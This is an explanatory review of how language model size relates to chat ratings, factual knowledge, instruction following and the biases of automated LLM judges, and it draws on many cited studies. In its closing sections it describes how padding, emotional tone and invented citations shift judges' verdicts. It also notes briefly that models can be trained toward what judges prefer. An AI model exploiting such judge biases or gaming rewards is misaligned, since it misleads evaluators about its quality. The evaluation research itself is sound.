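The 26B model beats the 12B model on all three tests with a third as many active parameters, so the inactive ones clearly help. But it falls well behind the 31B model on the two harder tests. Total and active parameter counts both appear to matter, and ratings from ordinary chats may not reflect the benefit of extra active parameters.

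The evidence suggests that total parameters predict factual knowledge better than active parameters do. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested models with short questions about facts ranging from the famous to the obscure, such as the founding year of a little-known institution. Across 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in accuracy, while active parameters explained 41%. This fits how these models work, since an expert that is inactive for one question may store the answer to another.

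Total parameters are a better guide than active parameters to how much knowledge a model stores, but active parameters better predict how fast it runs. The available samples are too small to show which count better predicts ratings.

Even a dense model's parameter count can be ambiguous. Google calls its smallest Gemma 4 model E2B because it has 2.3B "effective" parameters, but it has 5.1B including large lookup tables that add little computation.

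### Release date as a confounder

Release date is a confounder, a third factor that affects both size and ratings and so distorts the relation between them. Newer open models tend to be both larger and better trained. The table divides the 76 open models in the compar:IA ranking by release date. Typical size is the geometric mean, which keeps a few very large models from dominating the average.

| Released | Models | Typical size | Mean score | Gain per tenfold increase | Correlation |
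|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the end of 2024 | 21 | 31B | 875 | 80 | 0.48 |
| 2025 | 36 | 89B | 1010 | 54 | 0.47 |
| January to April 2026 | 19 | 177B | 1045 | 3 | 0.04 |

When models are compared only with others from the same period, the overall slope falls from 76 points to 49 per tenfold increase in size. About a third of the apparent effect of size therefore came from larger models being newer. At equal size, models from 2025 score about 113 points higher than earlier ones, a gain that would otherwise require a model roughly 200 times larger.

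The three release periods alone explain 40% of the variation in scores, and model size alone explains 27%. Together they explain 50%. For someone choosing from a list that covers several years, a model's release date is a better guide to scores than its parameter count.

The slope for 2026 is 3 points, but with only 19 models, the true slope could be anywhere from about −34 to 40, so this doesn't prove that size has stopped mattering. The two Gemma 4 models again have a strong influence, and removing them raises the slope to 22 points. Their high scores come from a ranking that Google didn't select, so the chart's flattering sample isn't the only reason they look good for their size.

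### The densing law

The "densing law" is an attempt to measure how fast developers are getting more from each parameter. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, began with a series of reference models that they had trained at different sizes. They estimated how performance in this series depends on size, and used the result to work out how many parameters a reference model would need to match a given model M. They called this number the effective size, N̂, and divided it by the model's actual size, N:

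density of M = N̂ / N

A 7B model that performs as well as a 14B reference model has an effective size of 14B and a density of 2. The researchers estimated effective size in two steps because small reference models score close to chance on many tests. They first predicted how much probability a reference model of each size would give to correct answers, then used stronger public models to relate that probability to test scores.

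They applied the method to 29 open base models and five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The highest density reached by any model grew exponentially:

ln(highest density) = At + B, with A ≈ 0.007 per day

The doubling time for capability density is ln 2 / 0.007, or about 99 days. Xiao and colleagues give the example of MiniCPM-1-2.4B, which came out about four months after Mistral-7B and matched it with 35% of the parameters. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* reports a doubling time of 3.5 months from a later version of the study, which covered 51 models released up to April 2025.

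At that rate, density grows about elevenfold in a year, so the best new 7B model should match one of the best models of about 75B from a year earlier. That is enough to reverse many rankings by parameter count. But the law describes the densest model at each date, and the average new model may have improved less. The law also concerns base models' test scores, not chat models' ratings.

Gemma's ratings allow a rough check of the densing law. Google DeepMind lists Gemma 3 27B at 1365 and Gemma 4 31B at 1452, so the rating rose 87 points in 13 months with little change in size. The densing law predicts a thirteenfold rise in density over that time. If ratings rise by 38 points (Qwen3.5 on Arena) to 76 points (all open models on compar:IA) per tenfold increase, that would add 43 to 85 points. The actual gain was slightly larger, though Gemma 4's reasoning mode probably accounts for some of it.

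### Facts need parameters, but reasoning needs fewer each year

Li argues that the densing law holds for skills such as reasoning but fails for factual knowledge. Better training can teach a skill to a smaller model, but an arbitrary fact, such as the year a contest began, can't be worked out from anything else and takes up space in the parameters. In earlier experiments, models could store 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter.

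To test this, Li fitted factual accuracy to log size and release date together for 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. If the densing law applied to facts, accuracy at a fixed size would rise by about 1.3 percentage points a month. The measured rise was 0.13 points, which is not distinguishable from zero. Li then repeated the fit for standard tests, using developers' published scores.

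| Test | Models | Variation explained by size | Gain per month at fixed size (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's factual questions | 93 | 91% | 0.09 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 90% | 0.03 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 30 | 71% | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 69% | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 52% | 1.99 |

Size explains less of the variation in scores on tests that depend more on reasoning, and scores on those tests improve faster without an increase in size. Size explains 27% of the variation in compar:IA scores, which is closer to the figures for reasoning tests than for factual ones. The samples differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they fit the earlier finding that Gemma 4 31B could tie with much larger models in votes while knowing less.

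### Why frontier models shrank

For a time, the leading closed models got smaller as they became more capable. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) noted that the largest models had grown from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to an estimated 1.8 trillion in GPT-4, but estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion.

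These estimates are based on speed and price. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second for $10 per million output tokens, while GPT-4 Turbo ran at up to 55 tokens per second for $30 and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Smaller models are faster and cheaper to run, but better hardware can also increase speed and a lower profit margin can also reduce the price. Erdil put the uncertainty for GPT-4o at a factor of two. Open models showed the trend more directly. Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 2, which has 123B parameters, both scored higher overall on tests than the original GPT-4.

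Erdil gave several reasons for the change. After ChatGPT's success, running models for users became a large part of developers' costs, so they could save money by training smaller models on more text. Developers also taught small models to imitate large ones. The Chinchilla scaling laws, published in 2022, had shown that earlier models were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. Models that reason at length produce many more tokens per answer, which makes fast, small models more valuable. Developers had also begun to use computing power to generate better training data, which improves a model without enlarging it.

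Erdil expected models to start growing again, and gave an 80% chance that most models of the next generation, due in early 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. Erdil also gave a 60% chance that frontier models would grow less than tenfold in the three years after that.

Developers haven't published the model sizes needed to check these forecasts. Li estimates sizes from factual knowledge and puts GPT-5 at about 2 trillion parameters (90% range 0.6 to 6.3 trillion) and GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion (1.5 to 15.1 trillion). On the same scale, GPT-4's accuracy corresponds to about 0.6 trillion and GPT-4o's to about 0.4 trillion. These estimates are consistent with Erdil's claim that GPT-4o was smaller than GPT-4 and that later models grew again, but they suggest a much smaller drop than Erdil does. The ranges are too wide to confirm either account.

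### Why families differ at the same scale

Differences between families also weaken the overall correlation, even among models of the same age. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) measured these differences for 77 base models in 21 families. The researchers combined scores from eight tests into a few general measures of ability. The main one, a weighted average of all the tests, captured nearly 80% of the variation between models. Within each family f, they then related ability S to the computation C used in training:

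S ≈ θ_f × log C + ν_f

Here θ_f is how much ability the family gains from more computation, and ν_f sets its starting level. C, the training computation, is about six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. If a developer trains every model in a family on the same amount of text, as Meta did with Llama 2, computation rises in proportion to size.

The straight line fitted very well within families, with computation explaining more than 90% of the variation, but the lines differed a great deal between families. A tenfold increase in computation raised the ability score by 0.52 for Llama 2 models but only 0.13 for OPT, an older Meta family. At 10^23 operations, the fitted scores were 0.34 for Qwen1.5, 0.12 for Llama 2 and −0.15 for OPT. At its rate of improvement, OPT would have needed thousands of times more computation to reach that Qwen1.5 score.

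Parameter count can predict performance well within a family and poorly across families because it doesn't account for how much text a model learned from or how efficiently its developer turned computation into ability. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B are the same size, but Meta trained the newer model on far more text. Ruan and colleagues studied base models for this analysis, and finished chat models also differ in their post-training.

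### Two studies that use other scores

Two studies from 2026 also relate size to performance. Neither measures win rates, but they show how the choice of task and models affects the result.

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 open models from five families on a task from psychology. In each short story, one character puts an object in a box and another moves it to a basket, either while the first character watches or while they are away. Each story ends with an unfinished sentence such as "John thinks the book is in the", and the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to "box" and "basket". No judge or voter was involved, so style couldn't affect the score.

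In a regression that also included the number of training tokens and whether the model had gone through instruction tuning, accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points per tenfold increase in parameters. Together the three factors explained 44% of the variation, but only size had a statistically significant effect. The relation was still loose, since the best model, a 13B version of OLMo 2, scored 74.5% and beat the 32B version. For every story, the model had to continue a text, which is what base models already do, so instruction tuning had little chance to help.

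*The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker relation on 236 questions about language and literature. Human experts graded 17 models' answers against ideal ones. Size and average score correlated at 0.56, but this included three closed models whose sizes the researchers had to estimate. Among the 14 open models, no measure of answer quality correlated significantly with size.

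That second result is weak evidence against an effect of size. With 14 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 to be statistically significant. The sample also included the 671B base version of DeepSeek V3, which scored 2.7% because it had no post-training, and one very large model near the bottom can hide a trend among the others. The abstract emphasises that size was unrelated to the number of partly correct answers, but that number doesn't necessarily rise with ability, because a better model may turn some partly correct answers into fully correct ones.

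The study is more informative about post-training than about size. Mistral's 14B Ministral 3 scored 2.5% as a base model and 34.9% after instruction tuning. The chat version of DeepSeek's V3, which is 48 times as large, scored 40.5%.

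## Size and instructions that a program can check

Automatically scored tests show more directly than ratings whether a model did what the user explicitly asked. Whether larger models pass these tests depends on how hard the instructions are and whether the developer trained the model to follow instructions of that kind.

### IFEval and IFBench scores by size

Most developers publish a score on IFEval, a test of whether models follow simple rules such as word limits. Many also publish a score on IFBench, which the Allen Institute for AI built from less familiar kinds of rules so that training on IFEval's 25 types would help less.

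The table gives both scores for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family. Most come from the model cards (data sheets) that Qwen released with the 9B, 27B and 397B models. The 0.8B scores come from LLM Stats' *Qwen3.5-0.8B vs Qwen3.5-9B Comparison*, the 2B score from Wizwand's *Knowledge & Instruction Following on IFEval (Accuracy)*, and the largest model's IFBench score from an unofficial guide, *Qwen 3.5*.

| Total parameters | Active parameters | IFEval | IFBench |
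|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 0.8B | 44.0 | 21.0 |
| 2B | 2B | 79.5 | – |
| 4B | 4B | 89.8 | 59.2 |
| 9B | 9B | 91.5 | 64.5 |
| 27B | 27B | 95.0 | 76.5 |
| 35B | 3B | 91.9 | 70.2 |
| 122B | 10B | 93.4 | 76.1 |
| 397B | 17B | 92.6 | 76.5 |

Among the five dense models, from 0.8B to 27B, scores on both tests rise with each increase in size. IFEval scores rise 46 points between 0.8B and 4B but only 5 between 4B and 27B. IFBench still separates the larger models, with scores rising 17 points between 4B and 27B. Beyond 27B, neither test shows a gain. The 397B model scores lower than the 27B on IFEval and the same on IFBench.

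The 27B model may do so well because it has the most active parameters. But active parameters don't fully explain the results either, because the 35B model uses only 3B per token and still beats the dense 9B model on both tests.

IFEval scores are too close to the ceiling to separate most current models. If a score of 92% is the share of its 541 prompts that a model satisfied, the standard error is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 541), or about 1.2 points. Two models would then have to differ by about 3 points for the gap to be unlikely to arise by chance. The 4B and 9B models differ by less than 2 points. Leading closed models score in the same range. GPT-5.2 scores 94.8, and Claude 4.5 Opus scores 90.9, slightly below Qwen3.5 9B. The test can show that a 0.8B model is worse than a 4B one, but it does little to distinguish models larger than 4B.

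Qwen's cards also list models from other developers and from its own previous generation.

| Model | Total parameters | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 4B | 89.8 | 59.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 21B | 88.2 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | 30B | 88.9 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 80B | 88.9 | 61.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 117B | 88.9 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 235B | 87.8 | 51.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 1,000B | 93.9 | – |

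The first six models differ almost sixtyfold in size, yet their IFEval scores are within 2 points of one another. Their IFBench scores vary more, but larger models don't consistently score higher. OpenAI's 20B model scores 13 points above Qwen3 235B, which scores barely higher than Qwen3 30B.

Models of similar size can differ by more than this. On Wizwand's *Other on IFEval*, models with 7B to 9B parameters range from 70 for a version of Ministral 3 to 90 for Qwen3.5 9B. Release date matters too. Wizwand's *Instruction on IFEval* lists 84.3 for Qwen2.5 72B, from 2024, and 88.5 for Google's newer and much smaller Gemma 4 E4B. Wizwand collects scores from separate papers with different settings, and its scores for Qwen3.5 4B alone range from 87 to 90. Small gaps in its lists are therefore not meaningful, though a 20-point gap is harder to dismiss.

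### Telling a model to give the wrong answer

Size has a much larger effect when an instruction conflicts with what a model usually does. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) tested the five dense Qwen3.5 models, which share an architecture and a post-training recipe. They gave each model every item with an ordinary instruction and with an altered one. The ordinary instruction asked for the correct option in a multiple-choice question, the sentiment of a text, or the answer to an arithmetic problem. The altered instruction asked for an incorrect option, the opposite sentiment, or twice the answer. They used three datasets for each task and averaged the results over three wordings of each instruction.

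A model that can't solve a problem may pick a wrong option by accident and so appear obedient. The failure rate therefore counts only items that the model answered correctly under the ordinary instruction:

failure rate = P(correct answer under the altered instruction | correct answer under the ordinary one)

RACE-Middle, a reading test for middle-school students, has 1,436 questions. The 0.8B model answered about 1,007 of them correctly. When it was then told to choose a wrong option on those questions, it chose the correct one again on about 964, a failure rate of 95.7%. The table shows the failure rates for all nine datasets, in percent.

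| Dataset | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-Middle (reading) | 95.7 | 98.0 | 80.7 | 25.1 | 4.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 79.8 | 92.1 | 36.1 | 20.1 | 0.5 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 70.6 | 83.6 | 30.8 | 15.7 | 1.4 |
| Social-media sentiment | 95.7 | 89.8 | 29.5 | 20.0 | 2.7 |
| Film-review sentiment | 93.6 | 84.1 | 36.8 | 49.9 | 8.6 |
| Financial-news sentiment | 97.7 | 94.1 | 32.5 | 57.3 | 2.4 |
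| MAWPS (arithmetic) | 60.8 | 24.2 | 25.2 | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| ASDiv (arithmetic) | 60.1 | 24.2 | 29.7 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| MultiArith (arithmetic) | 60.7 | 21.5 | 19.9 | 5.2 | 17.7 |

The 27B model failed far less often than the 0.8B model on every dataset. Lack of ability can't explain the small models' failures. The 0.8B model identified the sentiment of 93% of the financial news items, but when asked for the opposite label, it repeated the true label for nearly all of those items.

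The improvement isn't steady, however. The 2B model failed more often than the 0.8B model on all three multiple-choice tests, and the 9B model did worse than the 4B on two of the sentiment sets. The wording of the instruction explains much of the second reversal. On financial news, the 9B model's failure rate averaged 57% with a standard deviation of 47 points across the three wordings. That is possible only if it followed the instruction almost always with one wording and failed most of the time with the other two.

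MultiArith is the exception at the largest model size. The 27B model returned the undoubled answer on about 31 of the 175 problems it could solve, compared with 7 of 141 for the 9B model. Farajidizaji and Raina suggest that the largest model sometimes fell back on ordinary arithmetic. But the set has only 180 problems, and the two rates don't cover the same ones, because the 27B model could solve about 34 more.

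A low failure rate doesn't always mean that a model obeyed. Any answer other than the original counts as a success, so a model that replies to "give twice the answer" with a random number also passes. This probably makes the 2B model's arithmetic failure rates look better than they should. Random guessing on four-option questions would produce a failure rate of 25%, which is the 9B model's rate on RACE-Middle. The 27B model's rates on the multiple-choice tests are far lower, so it was clearly avoiding the right option rather than guessing. The researchers switched off extended reasoning and asked for an immediate answer, and small models might do better if they could first work out what the instruction requires.

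### Changing the correct answer

In *KCIF*, Murthy, Kumar and colleagues (2024) ran an earlier version of this test on 19 models with 1B to 405B parameters. They took questions from five knowledge and reasoning tests and told the models to alter the correct answer, for example by printing it in capitals, spelling it backwards or adding one to it. Unlike the Qwen3.5 models in the later study, these models could reason in writing before answering. A program then compared the final output with the expected text. The baseline is how often a model gave the letter of the correct option when it had no instruction to alter the answer.

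| Model | Baseline | After altered instructions | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 36% | 3% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55% | 24% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 75% | 36% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 81% | 51% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10% | 2% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 19% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79% | 38% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 83% | 42% | 49% |

The figures for the 405B model are averages of its scores on the five kinds of instruction. Murthy and colleagues report a relative fall of 41%, which doesn't match those scores.

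In every family, larger models lost a smaller share of their baseline score. Part of this is arithmetic, because every Qwen2.5 model lost between 30 and 39 percentage points, and the same loss is a smaller share of a higher baseline. KCIF therefore doesn't separate instruction-following from knowledge as cleanly as the later failure rate does. The best comparison is between the 14B and 72B Qwen models, whose baselines are only 6 points apart. With the altered instructions, the gap grew to 15 points, so knowledge of the answers doesn't fully explain the larger model's lead.

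The developer mattered as well. Qwen2.5 32B lost 40% of its baseline score, less than Llama 3.1 405B, which has more than twelve times as many parameters. Some weaknesses appeared at every size. When an instruction didn't apply, such as a request to add one to an answer that wasn't a number, models from small to frontier scale lost between 5% and 20%.

### A test of 256 models

In the largest comparison by number of models, *When Models Can't Follow*, Young, Gillins and Matthews (2025) sent 20 prompts to 256 models on a single day in October 2025 through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models. They conclude that size "does not consistently correlate" with instruction following, because some smaller models beat larger ones. But they don't give a figure for the correlation or list the models' sizes.

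The prompts are also poorly suited to testing whether size matters. Ten of the 20 only require the model to copy text from the prompt, such as "10007" or a short table, which a small model can do as well as a large one. Others require several steps, such as removing the vowels from a phrase, reversing it and adding a hyphen after every third character. Only 2.7% of models passed that prompt.

With 20 prompts, each answer moves a model's score by 5 points, and the score of a model that passes half of them has a standard error of about 11 points. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b tied with the larger gpt-oss-120b at 85% through one access point but scored 75% through another. Young and colleagues also stopped waiting for a reply after 10 seconds, which could count against large models and those that reason at length. Their results are therefore weak evidence that size has no effect, though they do show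 big differences between developers, from an average of 33% for Nvidia's models to 79% for xAI's.

### Many instructions at once

Two models that do about equally well on single instructions may differ more when a prompt contains several. If a model follows each instruction with probability p, and its failures are independent, it follows all k of them with probability p^k. If the IFEval scores of Qwen3.5 4B and 27B, 89.8% and 95.0%, were their chances of following any one instruction, their chances of following all of eight instructions would be 42% and 66%, a gap of 24 points instead of 5.

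In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) gave 20 models many more instructions at once. Each model had to write a business report that included between 10 and 500 specified words, and a program searched for each word. OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of its GPT-4.1 models, but it sells mini and nano as smaller versions. The table gives the share of required words that each one included.

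| Required words | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | 100% | 94% |
| 50 | 99% | 93% | 73% |
| 100 | 95% | 80% | 52% |
| 250 | 74% | 45% | 26% |
| 500 | 49% | 27% | 16% |

The three models perform about equally when asked to include ten words, but when asked to include 100, the largest includes almost twice as many as the smallest. xAI's Grok 3 and its mini version show the same pattern, including 62% and 36% of the words when asked for 500.

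Size predicted scores less well across generations and developers. GPT-4.1 mini included 27% of 500 required words, while the older, full-sized GPT-4o included only 15%. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet included 53%, more than the 45% from the newer and more expensive Claude Opus 4. DeepSeek R1 has 671B parameters but included only 31%. Models that write at length also have an advantage on this test, since a short report has little room for 500 required words. OpenAI's o3 wrote about 1,500 tokens when given 500 words, so roughly every third word had to be a required one, and the text became less coherent.

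Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) reports that these limits improved roughly tenfold when the test was rerun about a year later.

Including a word is one of the easiest things to ask of a model. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, used 36 kinds of constraint, from banned letters to sentences of steadily increasing length, and combined up to 12 of them. Failures on different constraints were nearly independent, so all-or-nothing success fell much faster than success on each one. Averaged over 15 models, the share of individual constraints satisfied followed

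72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

where k is the number of constraints. At k = 8 this gives 41%, but the models satisfied all eight only 5.7% of the time.

Size made little difference in the only comparison between models of the same generation with published sizes. Across all loads, Llama 3.1 70B satisfied 44.6% of constraints and met every constraint on 11.6% of prompts, while Llama 3.1 405B scored 46.4% and 12.4%. Much higher scores were possible, since GPT-5.5 reached 79.8% and 64.2%. Google's smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite satisfied 56.6% of constraints, against 42.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Pro met every constraint on 39.4% of prompts, against 24.1% for Flash-Lite. Which of the two follows instructions better depends on whether partial compliance is useful.

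Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters, came last on both measures, partly because of how it formatted its answers. Vasileva asked for answers inside a pair of tags and scored the whole response when a model left them out. Kimi used the tags only 67% of the time, so the program often checked its reasoning as well. Leaving out the tags is itself a failure to follow instructions, but it has little to do with size.

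Very long lists of rules can hide the effect of size as completely as very short ones. In Eliav's test, every model scored zero at 80 rules in all four prompt formats.

### Training for compliance

Developers can train models directly to follow checkable instructions, which is one reason size predicts this skill poorly across families. In reinforcement learning on verifiable instructions, the developer adds a rule to a prompt, such as a 100-word limit, and the model writes several answers. A program checks each answer, and the training algorithm makes those that passed more likely. This method doesn't need a person or another language model to judge the answers, so practice prompts cost little. The Allen Institute for AI used it in training its Tülu 3 models in 2024.

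In the only before-and-after comparison on Wizwand's list, Mellum 2 scored 69.1 on IFEval after instruction tuning and 76.5 after reinforcement learning. This 7-point gain is larger than the difference between Qwen3.5 4B and 27B, although Mellum 2 started lower and had more room to improve. Wizwand doesn't report what the reinforcement learning rewarded, so rewards for following checkable rules may account for only part of the gain.

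Training on familiar rules may not help a model follow new ones. Qwen3 30B and gpt-oss-20b score almost the same on IFEval, but gpt-oss-20b leads by 14 points on IFBench. One likely explanation is that Qwen's training taught it IFEval's kinds of rule better than it taught rule-following in general. A high IFEval score can therefore reflect practice as much as ability. The same problem can affect judged scores, since a model can be trained to produce answers the judge prefers.

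Training for reasoning can hinder compliance with instructions. Farajidizaji and Raina describe MathIF, a test by Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) that adds constraints to mathematical problems. Better mathematical reasoning did not necessarily bring better compliance, because a model could solve the problem and still ignore the constraint. This is unsurprising if the training reward depends only on the final answer, since breaking a rule about format or length then doesn't reduce the reward. *ReasonIF* (2025) found a more extreme problem when researchers gave open models such as gpt-oss, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 instructions about the reasoning itself, such as to use a particular language or stay within a length limit. Even the best model complied in fewer than 25% of its reasoning traces.

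Reasoning before an answer can also help a model follow instructions. *The Instruction Gap* (2026) counted broken instructions in business tasks, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 1,094 with thinking on and 1,202 with it off. In the test with 500 required words, thinking raised Claude Opus 4's score from 45% to 52% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 43% to 40%. These comparisons are between the same finished model with thinking on and off, while MathIF concerns what a model learned in training, so both sets of results can be right. In both, compliance changed while model size stayed the same.

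### Is size a better guide here than for win rates?

Within a family, size predicts compliance well among small models. From Qwen3.5 0.8B to 9B, the IFBench score triples and failures on conflicting instructions fall sharply. This pattern does not hold among larger models. From Qwen3.5 27B to 397B, the Arena rating rises by 46 points, but the IFEval score falls slightly and the IFBench score stays the same. A user who cares about simple, checkable rules therefore has less reason to choose the largest model than one who wants answers that Arena voters prefer.

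Across model families, the correlation between size and score depends on the test. Qwen's cards for its 9B and 27B models list IFBench and IFEval scores for ten open models of known size, from 4B to 235B. The correlation between log size and score is 0.03 for IFBench and −0.16 for IFEval, compared with 0.23 for the Arena ratings on Google's chart. All three are very uncertain, and Qwen and Google chose their lists to present small new models well. Several of the larger models on Qwen's cards are from an older generation, which lowers the correlation.

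KCIF gives the opposite result. Its overall ranking covers 12 open models from five developers, all released around the same time, with 7B to 405B parameters. The correlation between log size and score is 0.87 (95% range roughly 0.60 to 0.96), so size explains about three quarters of the variation. On compar:IA, the French voting site, the correlation was only 0.48 among models released by the end of 2024. KCIF's questions require knowledge as well as instruction-following, which probably strengthens the correlation.

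Above about 4B parameters, size therefore predicts IFEval scores less well than it predicts win rates, because most models now follow IFEval's instructions and developers can train for them. Size is a better predictor when an instruction goes against how a model usually responds or must be followed while solving a problem, at least among models released around the same time.

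## The known biases of automated judges

AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench use a language model in place of human voters, so any bias in that model becomes part of the scores. A judge is biased if something that should be irrelevant, such as which answer comes first, regularly changes its choice. Adding test questions averages out random mistakes but not bias. Bias distorts comparisons between small and large models if it helps one group more than the other.

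### GPT-4 as a judge in 2023

Much of the early confidence in automated judges came from Zheng and colleagues' measurements of how often GPT-4 agreed with people. They asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare six models' answers to MT-Bench questions. When neither side called a tie, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%, against 33% for random choices.

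GPT-4's agreement with human judges also rose with the gap between the two models, from about 70% for the closest pairs to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones. A good small model and a mediocre large one often make a close pair, so GPT-4 was least reliable on the comparisons that matter most for judging the effect of size.

The same study named three biases. To measure position bias, the researchers had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which gave pairs of similar quality, and showed the judge each pair in both orders.

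| Judge | Same choice in both orders | First answer both times | Second answer both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65% | 30% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 50% | 1% |
| Claude v1 | 24% | 75% | 0% |

This was a hard test, since the answers often differed so little that even a person could not have chosen between them.

To test for length bias, the researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list, and inserted the reworded copy before the original. This made the answers longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 each preferred the longer answer in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in two.

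The evidence for self-preference was weaker. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. But both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they could not determine from their data whether the models had a self-preference bias.

GPT-4 was also poor at grading mathematics. In 20 judgments on ten problems, it accepted a wrong answer as correct 14 times. It could solve at least one of these problems when asked separately, but seeing the wrong answers misled it.

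### A test of current judges

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) repeated tests of this kind in October 2026 for *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*. Two of their seven judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, represent the judges of 2024. The other five are current: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. The test material comes from CALM, a collection of judge-bias tests that other researchers published in 2025.

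Each item has a question and two answers, one better than the other. In 533 items on mathematics and science, both answers are correct but the worse one is less clear. The other 439 items are varied requests from datasets for preference training, each with a preferred and a rejected answer.

The researchers changed one thing at a time. They swapped the order of the answers, padded one with redundant sentences, reworded one in an emotional tone, added an invented citation to one, or added a sentence claiming that most people preferred one of the answers. They instructed every judge to ignore the answers' order, their length and the assistants' names.

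Judges sometimes change a verdict even when they receive exactly the same prompt again. The researchers therefore sent every original prompt twice and subtracted these chance changes:

excess = share of verdicts changed by the cue − share changed on a mere repeat

If a judge changes 26 verdicts in 100 after a cue and 10 in 100 on a repeat, the excess is 16 in 100. This slightly understates the cue's effect, because chance sometimes reverses a change that the cue caused. If the cue changes a share q of verdicts and chance independently changes a share r, the excess is q(1 − 2r). With r at 10%, an excess of 16 in 100 corresponds to a true effect of 20 in 100.

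The table gives the excess per 100 verdicts. In the test of broken reasoning, the verdict should change, so that figure is the share of flawed answers the judge failed to mark down, again corrected for chance.

| Change | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five judges of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers swapped | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 |
| Worse answer padded | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Better answer padded | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 |
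| Emotional tone, on either answer | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 |
| Invented citation on the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9 to 32 |
| Invented citation on the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 |
| Claimed majority for the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1 to 6 |
| Famous model's name on the worse answer | 10 | 6 | 1 to 6 |
| Reasoning of the better answer broken | 35 | 1 | 2 to 10 |
| Note on an assistant's favourite food | 4 | 5 | 1 to 7 |
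| Note on an assistant's identity, such as "refugee" | 4 | 3 | 0 to 2 |

Lukassen and colleagues count an excess as a bias only if it is reliably above 5. By that rule, current judges no longer show position bias, and claimed majorities and famous names no longer bias them. All five judges are still biased by tone and by padding and citations in the better answer. Averaged over all the tests, the typical judge of 2026 has an excess of 9.7, compared with 14.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 8.7 for GPT-4o. Judges' biases have therefore changed since GPT-4o, but the average excess has not fallen.

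### Padding, tone, citations and majorities

Length bias in automated judges has reversed, at least for padding. Padding the better answer raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 86% to 95%, while padding the worse answer lowered it to 72%. Among judges from 2026, padding the better answer lowers median accuracy from 97% to 85%, and padding the worse one hardly changes it.

The padding in the test only repeated what the answer had already said, and a reader may reasonably find the padded answer worse. The test doesn't show that current judges score down long answers that contain more information. A model that wins by adding detail could still benefit because its answers are longer.

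Emotional tone had the largest effect, but almost only when it was added to the better answer, where it reduced the current judges' median accuracy from 97% to 30%. The judges kept 56% of their verdicts when the better answer was made cheerful, 25% when it was made sad, 24% when fearful and 20% when angry. One angry rewrite of a correct solution begins "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?", and many people would also prefer a calm answer to that, but rejecting so many cheerful answers is harder to justify.

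Part of the effect may come from the rewrites being less clear, since clarity was the main difference between the better and worse answers. Some rewrites changed nearly every judge's verdict and others changed almost none, as one would expect if some rewrites really were bad answers. People would have to judge the same rewrites to determine how much of the effect is bias.

Adding an invented citation to an answer made GPT-3.5 Turbo more likely to choose it, but made GPT-4o and all five current judges less likely to. For the current judges, a citation on the worse answer raised median accuracy from 67% to 89%, and one on the better answer lowered it to 31%. Some of the citations were absurd, such as one that credited Nelson Mandela with a remark about the last step in how a bird leaves its nest. Rejecting such an answer may be good judgment, and the researchers did not test real sources.

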